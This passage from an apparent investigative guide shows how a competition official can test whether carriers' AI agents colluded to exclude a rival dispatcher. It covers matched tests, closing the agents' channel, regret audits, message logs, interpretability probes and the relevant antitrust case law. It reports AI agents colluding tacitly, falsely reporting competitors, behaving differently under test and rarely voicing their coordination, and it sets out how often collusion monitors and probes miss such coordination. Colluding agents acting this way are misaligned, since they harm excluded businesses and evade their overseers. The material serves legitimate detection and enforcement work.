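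### Using records that already exist

Even a sound matched test shows only how the agents treat insiders and outsiders relative to each other. The 14-point gap might mean that the dispatcher fares worse than she did before the network formed, or that the insiders fare better. Records from before the network formed can help show which.

Suppose that in the year before the network formed, the five carriers accepted 60% of the dispatcher's requests and 60% of each other's. They now accept 48% of hers and 62% of each other's. Some of her 12-point fall may have another cause, such as a shortage of trucks. At a second port with no such network, carriers accepted 61% of requests before and 56% after, a fall of 5 points. If the first port would otherwise have followed the same trend, both of its rates would now be 55%. On that assumption, whatever changed only at the first port left the dispatcher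 7 points worse off and the insiders 7 points better off.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if acceptance rates at the two ports would probably have changed in the same way without the network. The official can check this by seeing whether the rates moved together in earlier years. The second port is a poor comparison if the same five carriers also work there, or if the dispatcher moved some of her business there after the refusals began.

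Competition authorities also use statistical screens, which search market data for signs of a cartel. According to the OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022), interest in screens has grown partly because fewer cartel members are confessing in return for leniency. Leniency applications fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020. The UK CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) says the authority is screening for algorithmic collusion.

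Most of these screens test for price fixing, so they can miss exclusion. The table applies the main ones to the freight market.

| Pattern in the data | If carriers are fixing prices | If carriers are excluding outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Prices rise although costs don't | A common sign | A sign only if outsiders alone pay more |
| Prices vary less and stop following costs | A common sign | Not a sign |
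| Market shares stay stable | Carriers may have divided up the customers | Not a sign, since outsiders' shares should fall |
| Fewer carriers quote for each load | Insiders may be holding back quotes by agreement | Outsiders may have given up |
| A sudden, unexplained change | In prices, a cartel may have started or ended | In outsiders' acceptance rates, exclusion may have started |
| The same firms keep dealing with each other | Collusion may be easier to sustain | A sign if they used to deal with outsiders too |

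Price screens can even mislead, since targeted undercutting lowers average prices. The official should look for exclusion by applying the same statistical tools to outsiders' acceptance rates, delays and market shares. The date of a sudden change can also help rule out causes. If the dispatcher's acceptance rate fell two months before the agents joined the channel, the channel did not cause the fall.

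Screens also raise false alarms. Prices can move together because fuel costs rose for everyone, and an outsider's share can fall because her trucks are old. South Korea's screening system for rigged bids gave so many high scores that officials had trouble choosing which cases to investigate. The system contributed to three cases from 2007 to 2017, and to 13 more by 2021 as the authority improved it. The OECD concludes that screens seldom prove a breach and authorities mostly use them to decide which cases to open or prioritize.

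Any of these methods can miss outsiders who have already left. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about hiring, where a study of callbacks can't count people who were put off by a job advertisement and never applied. Suppose ten small carriers send requests to the five, which accept 60% of requests from half of these carriers and 30% from the other half, for an average of 45%. If the carriers with the 30% rate stop sending requests, the average rises to 60%, although the five treat nobody better. The official should therefore list every carrier that sent requests before the network formed, and ask those that stopped why.

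## Show that coordination caused the difference

The matched test found a 14-point gap between the insiders' acceptance rate and the dispatcher's, but it does not show the cause. The agents may have coordinated against her, but she may also be a worse customer, or each agent may have reached the same decision separately. To tell these explanations apart, the official needs observations that would differ depending on which is true.

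### Five explanations for one gap

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The dispatcher is a worse customer | The agents treat an insider with her record just as badly |
| Each agent separately favours its own kind | Each agent treats her worse even when it works alone, and rewriting her requests or changing her label narrows the gap |
| The agents share one model | The agents refuse the same requests, and moving one carrier to another model breaks the pattern |
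| The agents share data | Removing a shared list or feed narrows the gap, even with the channel open |
| The agents coordinate | Closing the channel narrows the gap, or an agent treats her differently when the other agents do |

Several of these causes can operate at once, so the official should ask how much of the gap each one explains.

Matched requests are identical, but the agents may remember who sent them. If they have noted that the dispatcher confirms bookings late, the official can give an invented insider the same record and see whether the agents refuse the insider too. Agents' own records can be incomplete or false, so the official also needs independent records, such as the port terminal's gate log. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), for example, competing agents could report each other for breaking rules, and some falsely reported competitors that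 had obeyed the rules.

Firms can act alike without coordinating because they share the same data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. Similarly, the five carriers might all subscribe to a credit service that wrongly lists the dispatcher as a late payer. The official can correct the entry and run the test again. But if the agents compiled the list of late payers together over the channel, the list is a product of coordination.

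### Closing the channel

The most direct test of coordination is to run the agents again without the channel. The official starts two sets of copies from the same saved state, closes the channel in one set, and sends both sets the same requests, for example 400 from insiders and 400 from the dispatcher.

| | Insiders' requests accepted | Dispatcher's requests accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel open | 62% | 48% | 14 points |
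| Channel closed | 57% | 52% | 5 points |

Closing the channel reduces the gap by 9 points. At face value, the channel explains about two thirds of the dispatcher's disadvantage. But the 9-point change depends on four acceptance rates, each with its own error. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.48 × 0.52/400 + 0.57 × 0.43/400 + 0.52 × 0.48/400) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 19 points, so the change is not yet statistically significant.

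With the channel open, the gap is clearly significant. With the channel closed, the gap is 5 points with an interval from −2 to 12, which is not significant. These results do not show whether the two gaps differ from each other, so the official can't yet conclude that the channel made the difference.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 9 points, the official needs about 950 requests in each of the four groups, or 3,800 in total. Detecting the 14-point gap takes only about 195 in each of two groups, or 390 in total. The channel's effect is smaller than the gap, which multiplies the requests needed per group by (14/9)², or about 2.4. It is also a difference between two gaps, which doubles the variance and therefore the requests needed. So each group has to be nearly five times as large, and there are twice as many groups.

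Statisticians call this kind of effect an interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, in a study of a given size, an interaction has twice the standard error of a simple difference. If the interaction is also half as large as the simple difference, detecting it takes 16 times as much data. The freight test needs only about ten times as much because its interaction (9) is more than half its simple difference (14).

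Comparing the answers within matched pairs can reduce the number of pairs needed. In the first test, the agents gave both versions of a request the same answer in 74% of pairs. If they did so as often with the channel closed, the standard error of the change would fall to about 3.5 points, and 400 pairs in each set would be enough to make a 9-point change significant. The official cannot know this in advance, so planning for 950 is safer.

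As in the matched test, the requests have to be independent. Agents that talk to each other can carry one early decision through a whole run, so four hundred requests in a single run might amount to little more than one observation. Agrawal and colleagues found that the first bids could set the course of an entire trading session, so they started each session with random bids and compared whole sessions. The official should likewise restart the agents many times and send a few requests in each run.

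Closing the channel can also understate its effect, because agents remember what they agreed earlier. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents colluded by accepting each other's conclusions. Some continued after the researchers told them the reward for it had stopped, even when their instructions no longer asked them to maximise reward. The official should therefore add a set of copies with the channel closed and memories restored to the day before the network formed. If the gap disappears only in that set, the agents may still be following an earlier agreement.

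The test can also wrongly suggest that the agents used the channel to favor insiders. Without the channel, the agents don't know where each other's trucks are, so they may accept fewer requests from insiders because they plan less well. To check this, the official can run another set in which the channel carries only truck locations and free slots. If the gap stays at 14 points, better planning may explain it. If the gap falls to 5, the other messages caused the difference.

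Finally, agents can coordinate without messages. They did so in the simulated market of Fish and colleagues, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reuses to test regulation. So tacit collusion could explain the 5 points that remain after the channel closes. The official can test for this by replacing four of the agents with simple programs that always trade with the dispatcher. If the fifth agent then starts to accept her requests, its earlier refusals depended on what the others did.

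When the carriers kept no copies of their agents, nobody can restart them, but the official can use the dates on which carriers joined the network as a rougher substitute. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* describes a test by the economist Joseph Harrington for firms that use the same outside company's pricing algorithm. If the firms agreed to adopt the algorithm, its prices should rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should on average charge more than other firms. The official could similarly check whether carriers already in the network refused the dispatcher more often each time another carrier joined.

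### Inspecting and probing the program

In 2018, Harrington pointed out that investigators can inspect a pricing program directly, which they cannot do with a manager's thoughts. He proposed that regulators read the program's code or feed it invented market conditions and watch how it responds. They would look for a scheme of reward and punishment, in which the program keeps its price high as long as rivals do and retaliates when one of them cuts its price.

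*Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) points out that a firm that lowers its price after a rival does may be competing rather than retaliating. Punishment that costs the punisher money in the short term is stronger evidence of coordination, because it makes sense only as a way to keep others coordinating.

The official can look for the same thing in the freight market by giving one carrier's agent two histories that are identical, except that in one of them another insider sold the dispatcher return loads last month. If the agent stops trading with that insider in that history only, and loses profitable loads by doing so, it is helping to enforce a boycott.

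Hartline and colleagues doubt that either of Harrington's approaches is enough. Reading code takes experts a long time and can expose trade secrets, and experts can learn little about a neural network's behaviour from its code. Language-model agents are somewhat easier to inspect because their instructions, partner lists and notes are often in plain text. An official should read those first.

Probing can test only a tiny share of the situations a program may face. A program may also behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's cars did when regulators measured their emissions. A probe can therefore show that an agent punishes others, but not that it never does.

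*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) explores a more systematic inspection method, which maps how a pricing program responds to each situation and checks whether the map's structure reveals collusion. The method requires no knowledge of demand or of how the program learned. The paper starts with Q-learning programs, whose responses fit in a table. The method may be hard to apply to the carriers' agents, because a language model's responses don't fit in one.

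### Testing prices for regret

Hartline and colleagues propose to audit the data instead of the program. Their test asks whether a seller could have earned more by charging other prices while everyone else behaved as they did. The amount it missed is called regret. Suppose a seller with a unit cost of c charges a price p_t in round t, and would have sold x_t(p) units in that round at any price p. Over T rounds, its regret is

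R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(p_t) − c) × x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) × x_t(p_t)].

σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "whenever you charged €92, charge €91 instead". The seller's regret is the most that any such rule would have added to its average profit. A competitive seller keeps adjusting towards its best price, so its regret should shrink towards zero, whereas colluding sellers pass up profitable price cuts, so their regret stays high.

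In the earlier freight example, a haul costs €80 and the five carriers each charge just under €92. Suppose each has enough trucks for all 1,000 loads. Each carries 200 and earns about €2,400 a month. One of them could have charged €91, carried all 1,000 and earned €11,000. Its regret is therefore at least €8,600 a month, and it fails the audit.

Suppose, as in the original version, that each carrier has trucks for only 200 loads. At a lower price, none of the five would have hauled more loads, and at a higher price they would have lost loads to the sixth carrier, whose cost is €92. All five therefore have zero regret and pass the audit. But the sixth carrier's cost is €92 only because the five refuse to sell it return loads. The audit can miss this exclusion because it takes the rival's cost as given.

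The audit uses replacement rules because comparing a seller's prices with the best single price would be too lenient. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Buyers value each product at between 0 and 1, and the first seller can tell when a buyer values both products at less than 0.5. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it would pass the lenient test. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, which the audit detects. The hotels that charge more on weekdays can still pass if each price is the best one for its day.

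Nobody observes what a seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Hartline and colleagues therefore want sellers to occasionally try every price at random and record the probability of each. If a seller charges €85 with 2% probability, the auditor counts each sale at that price fifty times to estimate what the seller would have sold by charging €85 in every round.

The audit needs a lot of data. With five possible prices, each tried at least 2% of the time, its formula requires about 90 million rounds to estimate regret to within 10% of the highest price with 95% confidence. At 1,000 loads a month, collecting that much data would take 7,500 years. The formula guarantees accuracy in the worst case, so less data may be enough in practice, but the audit suits a large online shop much better than a freight route.

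A seller that passes has shown that its prices were close to its best response given some plausible cost, which may not be its real cost. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated sellers whose Q-learning programs reached prices above the competitive level. These sellers failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but could pass when the auditor accepted much higher costs as plausible. Passing also applies only to the period covered by the data. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a competitive program and a collusive one passes if it ends up using the competitive one.

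Failing does not prove collusion either, because a badly designed program can also miss profitable prices. Hartline and colleagues think it is fair to fail such sellers anyway, since good programs are readily available. The 2025 version no longer requires sellers to try every price, but the auditor assumes the worst about any prices they leave out.

More recent papers disagree about what the audit can catch. Some researchers had described a market in which prices rise without threats, even though one seller has no regret. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) argues that this is not collusion, because one seller is behaving uncompetitively while the other responds as well as it can. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) raises a more serious problem by showing that a group can profit from coordinating while each member's prices, taken alone, look competitive.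 Tests of one seller's price level cannot detect this, and the regret audits do not identify it either. An official should therefore compare the five carriers' records side by side rather than clear them one at a time.

### Reading the messages

If the channel log survives, it may show directly what the agents arranged. An official with thousands of conversations will probably have a language model sort them first, but the model can miss a lot. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to push through a bad option. Two models read only the public discussion that came before the vote. With false alarms allowed in 1% of honest discussions, one model caught 10% of the attempts and the other caught 25%. Both looked nearly perfect when they also saw the votes, so an official should not trust a success rate measured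 on logs that reveal the outcome.

Suppose the carriers' log holds 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are collusive. At the better model's error rates, the official would receive 25 collusive conversations and 99 honest ones. About four in five flags would be wrong, and the other 75 collusive conversations would go unnoticed. People therefore have to read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest.

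The models did badly mainly because they had little evidence to find. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the bad option in public before the vote, and the models could not see the colluders' private channel. The two models were also fairly small, and Mohsin and Rahman did not test the largest commercial ones. An official with the full log has a much better chance of detecting collusion. The researchers also tried a simple word-counting program on another team's data, in which agents colluded openly in their channel. It scored 0.89, meaning it would rank a collusive case above an honest one 89% of the time, while guessing would score 0.5.

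The official should also compare what the agents write with what they do, as *Colosseum* (2026) does when it audits cooperating agents. An agent's promise to hold slots for another carrier is stronger evidence if the terminal's records show that the agent then held them.

The log can also show which agents influence others. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents that could talk to each other raised prices step by step, with one trying a higher price and the others quickly following. An official who saw only the final prices would not know which agent had led.

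*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labels each message as supporting another agent, questioning it or merely informing it, then maps the results as a network to find groups whose members support each other heavily. A group's exclusion score combines this loyalty with the share of outsiders that its members attack. The full system, which also gives suspected agents test questions, identified colluding agents with up to 88% accuracy. The colluders in these experiments were instructed to mislead the others, so accuracy may be lower for agents that gradually start coordinating without instructions. Five carriers that deal with each other every day would also score high on loyalty, even if they weren't boycotting anyone.

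The official can test whether a particular message mattered by deleting it and running the agents again. Suppose one agent writes "keep Thursday's return loads for us", and another then refuses the dispatcher. The official restores the second agent to the moment before its refusal and runs it 20 times with the message and 20 times without. If it refuses her 18 times with the message and 6 times without, the message very probably influenced the decision. This is a small version of the channel test that also links the refusal to a specific message and its sender.

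### Looking inside the models

A model's internal activity may reveal coordination that its messages do not. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on activity recorded while the model writes, to tell colluding agents from honest ones. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on blackjack games in which players secretly signalled the card count. For each of four models, the best way of combining the probe results for different agents scored 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of 20 colluding games. But no single way of combining the probe results was best on every task, so an official would not know in advance which to trust.

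Mohsin and Rahman found that probes of this kind mostly detect whether someone told the agent to collude. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The published method could not distinguish these agents from colluders, scoring 0.46. A probe also trained on refusals scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input. Another probe, trained on agents that were free to join or refuse, still scored 0.73 without the instruction. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts.

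Probes may still be useful when a collusive goal is hidden in the model. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into some agents and gave them no instruction to collude, and their strongest probe separated these agents from honest ones with a score of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, the probe flagged between 21% and 28% of the honest runs. An official would have to reset the threshold using the carriers' ordinary traffic. Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, so the company that runs a closed model would have to cooperate.

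The freight case is even harder because the carriers told their agents only to keep the trucks full and the margins healthy. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing at detecting collusion that nobody had asked for, while Rose and colleagues found that their probes kept some of their ability. In one set of such cases, Rose and colleagues found that the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. If the carriers' agents behave like that, neither the log nor a probe is likely to be conclusive, and the best evidence will come from comparing how the agents treat the dispatcher when the channel is open and when it is closed.

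## Decide whether there was an unlawful agreement

Suppose the tests show that the five carriers' agents refuse the dispatcher far more often when the channel is open. That explains her losses but doesn't make the refusals unlawful. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty apply only if separate firms coordinated in a way that counts as an agreement or something close to one. A court has to decide who the parties are, whether they agreed, and whether the agreement is unlawful in itself or only if its effects are harmful.

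### Who the parties are

Copies of a model can be hard to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and consults models from several other companies. Together, they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission, and it is unclear whether one AI did this or many.

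Competition law largely avoids this problem because it counts businesses that make their own decisions. In *Copperweld* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. In *American Needle* (2010), it held that 32 football teams were separate parties when they licensed their logos through a jointly owned company. By the same reasoning, twenty copies of a model cannot form an unlawful agreement with each other if they all work for one carrier, but five identical copies can if each works for a different carrier. The official therefore needs to identify the carrier each agent was acting for, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identification.

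A carrier may argue that nobody told its AI agent to refuse the dispatcher. This defence often fails when an employee is responsible. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a Portland hotel threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not help pay to attract conventions. His managers had told him not to join such a boycott, but an appeals court still held the company liable. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2013, after three Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a currency dealer that competed with them. One bank objected that its employee had no authority to agree to this, but the court held that the bank could be liable even if he had none.

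Courts have yet to settle whether these rules cover AI agents. A court could treat the agent as an employee, making the carrier responsible for what it does at work, or as a tool, making its acts the carrier's own. The carrier has a better defence if an outside company runs the agent. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for an independent contractor's collusion only if it controlled the contractor, knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. Experiments have repeatedly shown agents colluding on price, so a carrier will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the collusion.

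Ignorance matters more in American criminal cases, where prosecutors must prove intent. A firm that wins a civil case can recover three times its loss.

It also doesn't matter whether the agents' messages created a binding contract, since courts would not enforce an illegal bargain anyway. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing, so it would be odd if agents could agree to haul a load but not to refuse one.

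### When conduct amounts to an agreement

A firm that acts alone is mostly free to choose its customers. In the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Colgate & Co* (1919), a manufacturer announced resale prices for its goods and refused to supply shops that charged less. This was lawful as long as the manufacturer did not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. A year later, in *Schrader's Son*, the Court contrasted such a refusal with agreements "express or implied from a course of dealing or other circumstances". Each of the five carriers may therefore refuse the dispatcher if it decides alone, but an agreement to refuse her can be unlawful even if nobody put it into words.

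*Interstate Circuit* (1939) shows how a court can infer an agreement. The manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents and stop showing double features. Each letter named all eight, so every distributor knew the others had received the same request. They largely complied, although any that did so alone would have risked losing business. The Supreme Court found an agreement without direct evidence that the distributors had spoken to each other. It added that knowingly joining a plan for joint action was enough to establish a conspiracy.

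In *Twombly* (2007), customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to keep newcomers out and to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to do both, and similar conduct alone did not plausibly suggest an agreement. This is a serious obstacle for the dispatcher, who would need to point to more than the agents' similar conduct before a court would let her demand their logs. An official with the power to obtain records is in a much better position.

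Between these two cases, courts look for further evidence, such as conduct that would make no sense unless the others joined in. In the freight example, a carrier that stops selling return loads on its own loses its €600 a month in fees and gains nothing, because the dispatcher can buy from the other four. Refusing is profitable only if all five carriers do it. But this is also true of tacit collusion, in which each carrier merely expects the others to refuse, so it doesn't prove an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit*, the letter provided the missing evidence of an agreement, and a message in the channel could do the same here.

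EU law requires less, because Article 101 covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The closest case is *Eturas* (2016), about an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies shared. The system's administrator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts and changed the software to apply it. The Court of Justice held that a court may presume that agencies that knew of the message took part, even if they never replied. An agency could rebut this by showing that it had objected, reported the message to the authorities or regularly given larger discounts. But a court could not conclude that an agency had read the message merely because the administrator had sent it.

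Under the *Eturas* rule, silence could count against the five carriers. The log may show that an agent processed a message urging refusal, and a court might then treat the carrier as knowing about it. The court would have to decide whether an agent's knowledge counts as its principal's when no manager reads the channel. A carrier could protect itself by having its agent reject such messages and alert a person. Having the agent continue to trade with the dispatcher would also help.

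### A provider as the hub

Competitors can also coordinate through a company they all deal with. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The common company is the hub, and its contracts with the competitors are the spokes. American courts generally also look for an understanding among the competitors themselves, called the rim.

*Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) shows how a hub can organise a boycott. The toy retailer was worried about low-priced warehouse clubs, so it persuaded at least ten toy makers to stop selling the clubs the same toys that other shops sold. The makers did not want to give up these sales while their rivals kept theirs, so the retailer passed assurances from one maker to another. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the makers had agreed with one another.

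Using the same software does not by itself create a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) describes *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a 2025 appeals court ruling that competing hotels are merely acting in parallel when they all subscribe to the same price-recommendation service. The Supreme Court declined to review it. The hotel guests who sued did not argue on appeal that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another, so the ruling may not protect a network whose agents share plans.

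In the UK, the CMA warns that firms can break the law by exchanging sensitive information indirectly, for example through an algorithm provider. A firm may be liable if it could reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential data, even if nobody told the firm that it did. The provider may be liable too.

### Which boycotts are unlawful in themselves

American courts condemn a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without weighing their effects. They weigh the effects of most others under the rule of reason. Either rule can apply to an agreement to refuse to deal with an outsider, and the Supreme Court has changed over time when each one does.

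The US Supreme Court considered the dress manufacturers' boycott in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). The guild circulated its list of offenders, audited members' books and fined members who sold to shops on the list. In 1936 its members sold more than 60% of American women's garments priced at $10.75 or more wholesale, so most shops needed some of their dresses. The guild wanted to show that the boycott was a reasonable defence against copying. The court held that this was irrelevant, just as it is irrelevant whether a cartel's prices are reasonable.

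In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the Supreme Court applied the same approach to a single victim. Klor's, a small appliance shop in San Francisco, claimed that the department store next door had arranged with ten manufacturers and their distributors to stop supplying Klor's or to charge it more. The defendants answered that hundreds of other shops sold appliances, so customers still had plenty of choice. The court rejected this defence and said that monopoly can grow by eliminating small businesses "one at a time". The ruling helps the dispatcher, who may be unable to show that shippers are worse off. It also conflicts with Krattenmaker and Salop's economic test, under which a rise in one rival's costs matters only if it gives the excluding firms power over price.

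The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops bought goods through a cooperative, which shared its profits with members as rebates. The cooperative expelled one shop without a hearing. The shop could still buy at the price members paid before rebates, but it lost the rebates, which had been worth about $10,000 in its last year. The court held that such an expulsion is not illegal per se unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. It reasoned that joint buying can lower costs and that a cooperative needs membership rules. Whether the shop received a fair hearing did not affect whether the expulsion was legal under antitrust law.

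In *NYNEX Corp. v. Discon, Inc.* (1998), the US Supreme Court added that the per se rule covers only boycotts that involve an agreement between direct competitors. Discon removed old equipment for New York's telephone company. It claimed that the telephone company's purchasing arm had switched to a more expensive supplier in return for a secret rebate, and passed the inflated cost on to telephone customers. Even if the scheme deceived regulators and drove Discon out of business, the per se rule didn't apply, because the agreement was between a buyer and a supplier. Discon therefore had to prove that the scheme harmed competition, not just Discon itself.

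A victim can win without an agreement between competitors. In 2001 a broadcasting company claimed before the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit that it had been shut out of professional golf tournaments. The company had not shown a boycott by competitors, but the court allowed it to try to prove its case under the rule of reason.

These cases suggest the official should separate two complaints. If the five agreed not to sell return loads to the dispatcher, they were direct competitors acting together to deny a rival something she needs. They are five of the six carriers on the route, so a court could well condemn the agreement outright if she has nowhere else to buy return loads. If they only kept her out of a channel that helps them plan trips, the case looks more like the stationers' cooperative, and a court would probably weigh the effects of excluding her.

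EU law makes a similar distinction between agreements whose object is to restrict competition and those that merely have that effect. The Court of Justice put the Slovak banks' agreement in the first category, which is treated more strictly. The banks said Akcenta had been operating illegally, but the court held this was irrelevant because banks may not take it upon themselves to remove a competitor.

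### RealPage

The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of agreement behind RealPage's rent-setting software. In the first, RealPage and landlords agreed to share and use private rent and lease data. In the second, each landlord agreed with RealPage to use software that both knew would align competitors' prices. According to the statement, the parties described this as a rising tide that raises all ships.

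The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software. It said RealPage had gathered so much private data that other software companies could not compete unless they made similar deals with landlords. Those companies were outsiders in much the same way as the dispatcher.

The settlement changes both the data and the software:

| What the government objected to | What the settlement requires |
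|---|---|
| Recommending rents from competitors' private data | The software may use only the owner's own private data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models on current private data | The data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Learning about local markets from private data | Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones may not distinguish areas within the country |
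| A firm lower limit on prices but a flexible upper one | Prices may pass both limits by the same percentage, which the landlord sets |
| Accepting recommendations automatically | Each landlord must choose its own settings, and RealPage may not reward acceptance |
| Meetings where landlords discussed pricing | RealPage may not host discussions of pricing strategy or of trends based on private data |

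A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months. The government may also inspect the code. The terms last seven years, but the department can end them after four.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own case against the company was continuing. Renters separately reached settlements with RealPage and landlords worth $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court had approved the deal.

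These settlements leave the main legal question open, because no court decided after a trial whether landlords who used the same software had agreed with each other. In 2023 the judge in the renters' case let it proceed, but under the rule of reason instead of treating the alleged agreement as automatically illegal. The settlement terms would also do little for the dispatcher, because they restrict only shared data and features that align prices. A provider could have all its agents refuse the same carrier without using anyone's data.

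### State laws on shared algorithms

Some US states have passed laws about shared pricing algorithms. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt the price or term it recommends.

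Commercial terms include availability and level of service, so the law could cover an algorithm that recommends refusing the dispatcher. But neither ban applies if the carriers follow the recommendation willingly and without conspiring. The law may help her more at the start of a case, because a plaintiff under California's antitrust law need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, though the complaint must still make a conspiracy plausible.

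New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that collects and analyses several landlords' data. A violation is easier to prove than a conspiracy, but the law covers only rented homes, so a freight carrier could not rely on it.

### Whether algorithms should change the rule on tacit collusion

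Tacit collusion can raise prices as much as an explicit cartel, yet American courts have long treated it as lawful. Sethi gives two practical reasons. First, competitors may raise prices at the same time because they are colluding or because their costs have risen, so parallel increases are weak evidence of collusion. Second, even if a court were sure that firms were colluding, it could hardly order them to ignore each other's public prices, and it would not want to set prices itself.

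Sethi argues that neither reason holds for algorithms. Experts can inspect or probe a program for reward and punishment, much as Harrington proposed. If they find them, a court can tell the firm to use a different program, without setting the firm's prices or hiding other firms' prices from it. Sethi would therefore treat the choice of a collusive algorithm as a tacit agreement, even if the firms never communicated.

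The argument about remedies is the stronger of the two, because a carrier can replace an agent that punishes rivals far more easily than a manager can forget what a rival charges. Proof is harder than Sethi suggests, at least for language models, because no probe can clear an agent completely. A carrier also needs to know in advance which agents are unlawful, which is hard to tell when even ordinary instructions can lead to high prices.

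*Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) argues that simple programs that copy a competitor's price can collude by accident. Many online sellers use such programs. In one case, a bookseller priced a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the bookseller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached $24 million.

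A seller can profit from raising its price if it knows that its rivals' programs will copy the rise. Suppose four of the five carriers copy the fifth's quote every morning. If the fifth raises its quote from €80 to €91, the others follow and it loses no loads to them. With 200 loads each a month, every carrier earns an extra €2,200, although four of them never decided to charge more. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of doing something similar with a program called Project Nessie. The FTC alleges that the program predicted when other shops would follow a price rise and earned Amazon more than $1 billion. It brought this claim under its power to stop unfair methods of competition, which does not require an agreement, and in 2024 a judge allowed the claim to proceed.

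Schwartz doubts that antitrust law can cover accidental collusion without discouraging useful programs, since copying a rival's price cut is also how shops compete. Schwartz would instead require firms to take reasonable care that their programs are not too easy to lead. Schwartz also doubted that sophisticated algorithms could yet learn to collude on their own, but experiments by Fish and colleagues suggest they can.

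Both papers are about prices, but refusals could spread the same way. If each carrier's agent declines customers whom other carriers have recently declined, one mistaken refusal could lead all five carriers to refuse the dispatcher.

### Three versions of the refusal

Suppose first that one agent writes in the channel, "No return loads for the sixth carrier this month," and the other four stop selling to her. This resembles *Interstate Circuit*, because each agent knew that the others had received the same invitation. If the refusals disappear when the message is deleted, the evidence of an agreement is strong. In the United States, the carriers' best defence would be that no person agreed to anything, but *Hilton Hotels* suggests that this may fail. A court that rejects this defence could condemn the boycott without weighing its effects. In the EU, a carrier whose agent read the message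 and stayed silent would have to show that it did not take part.

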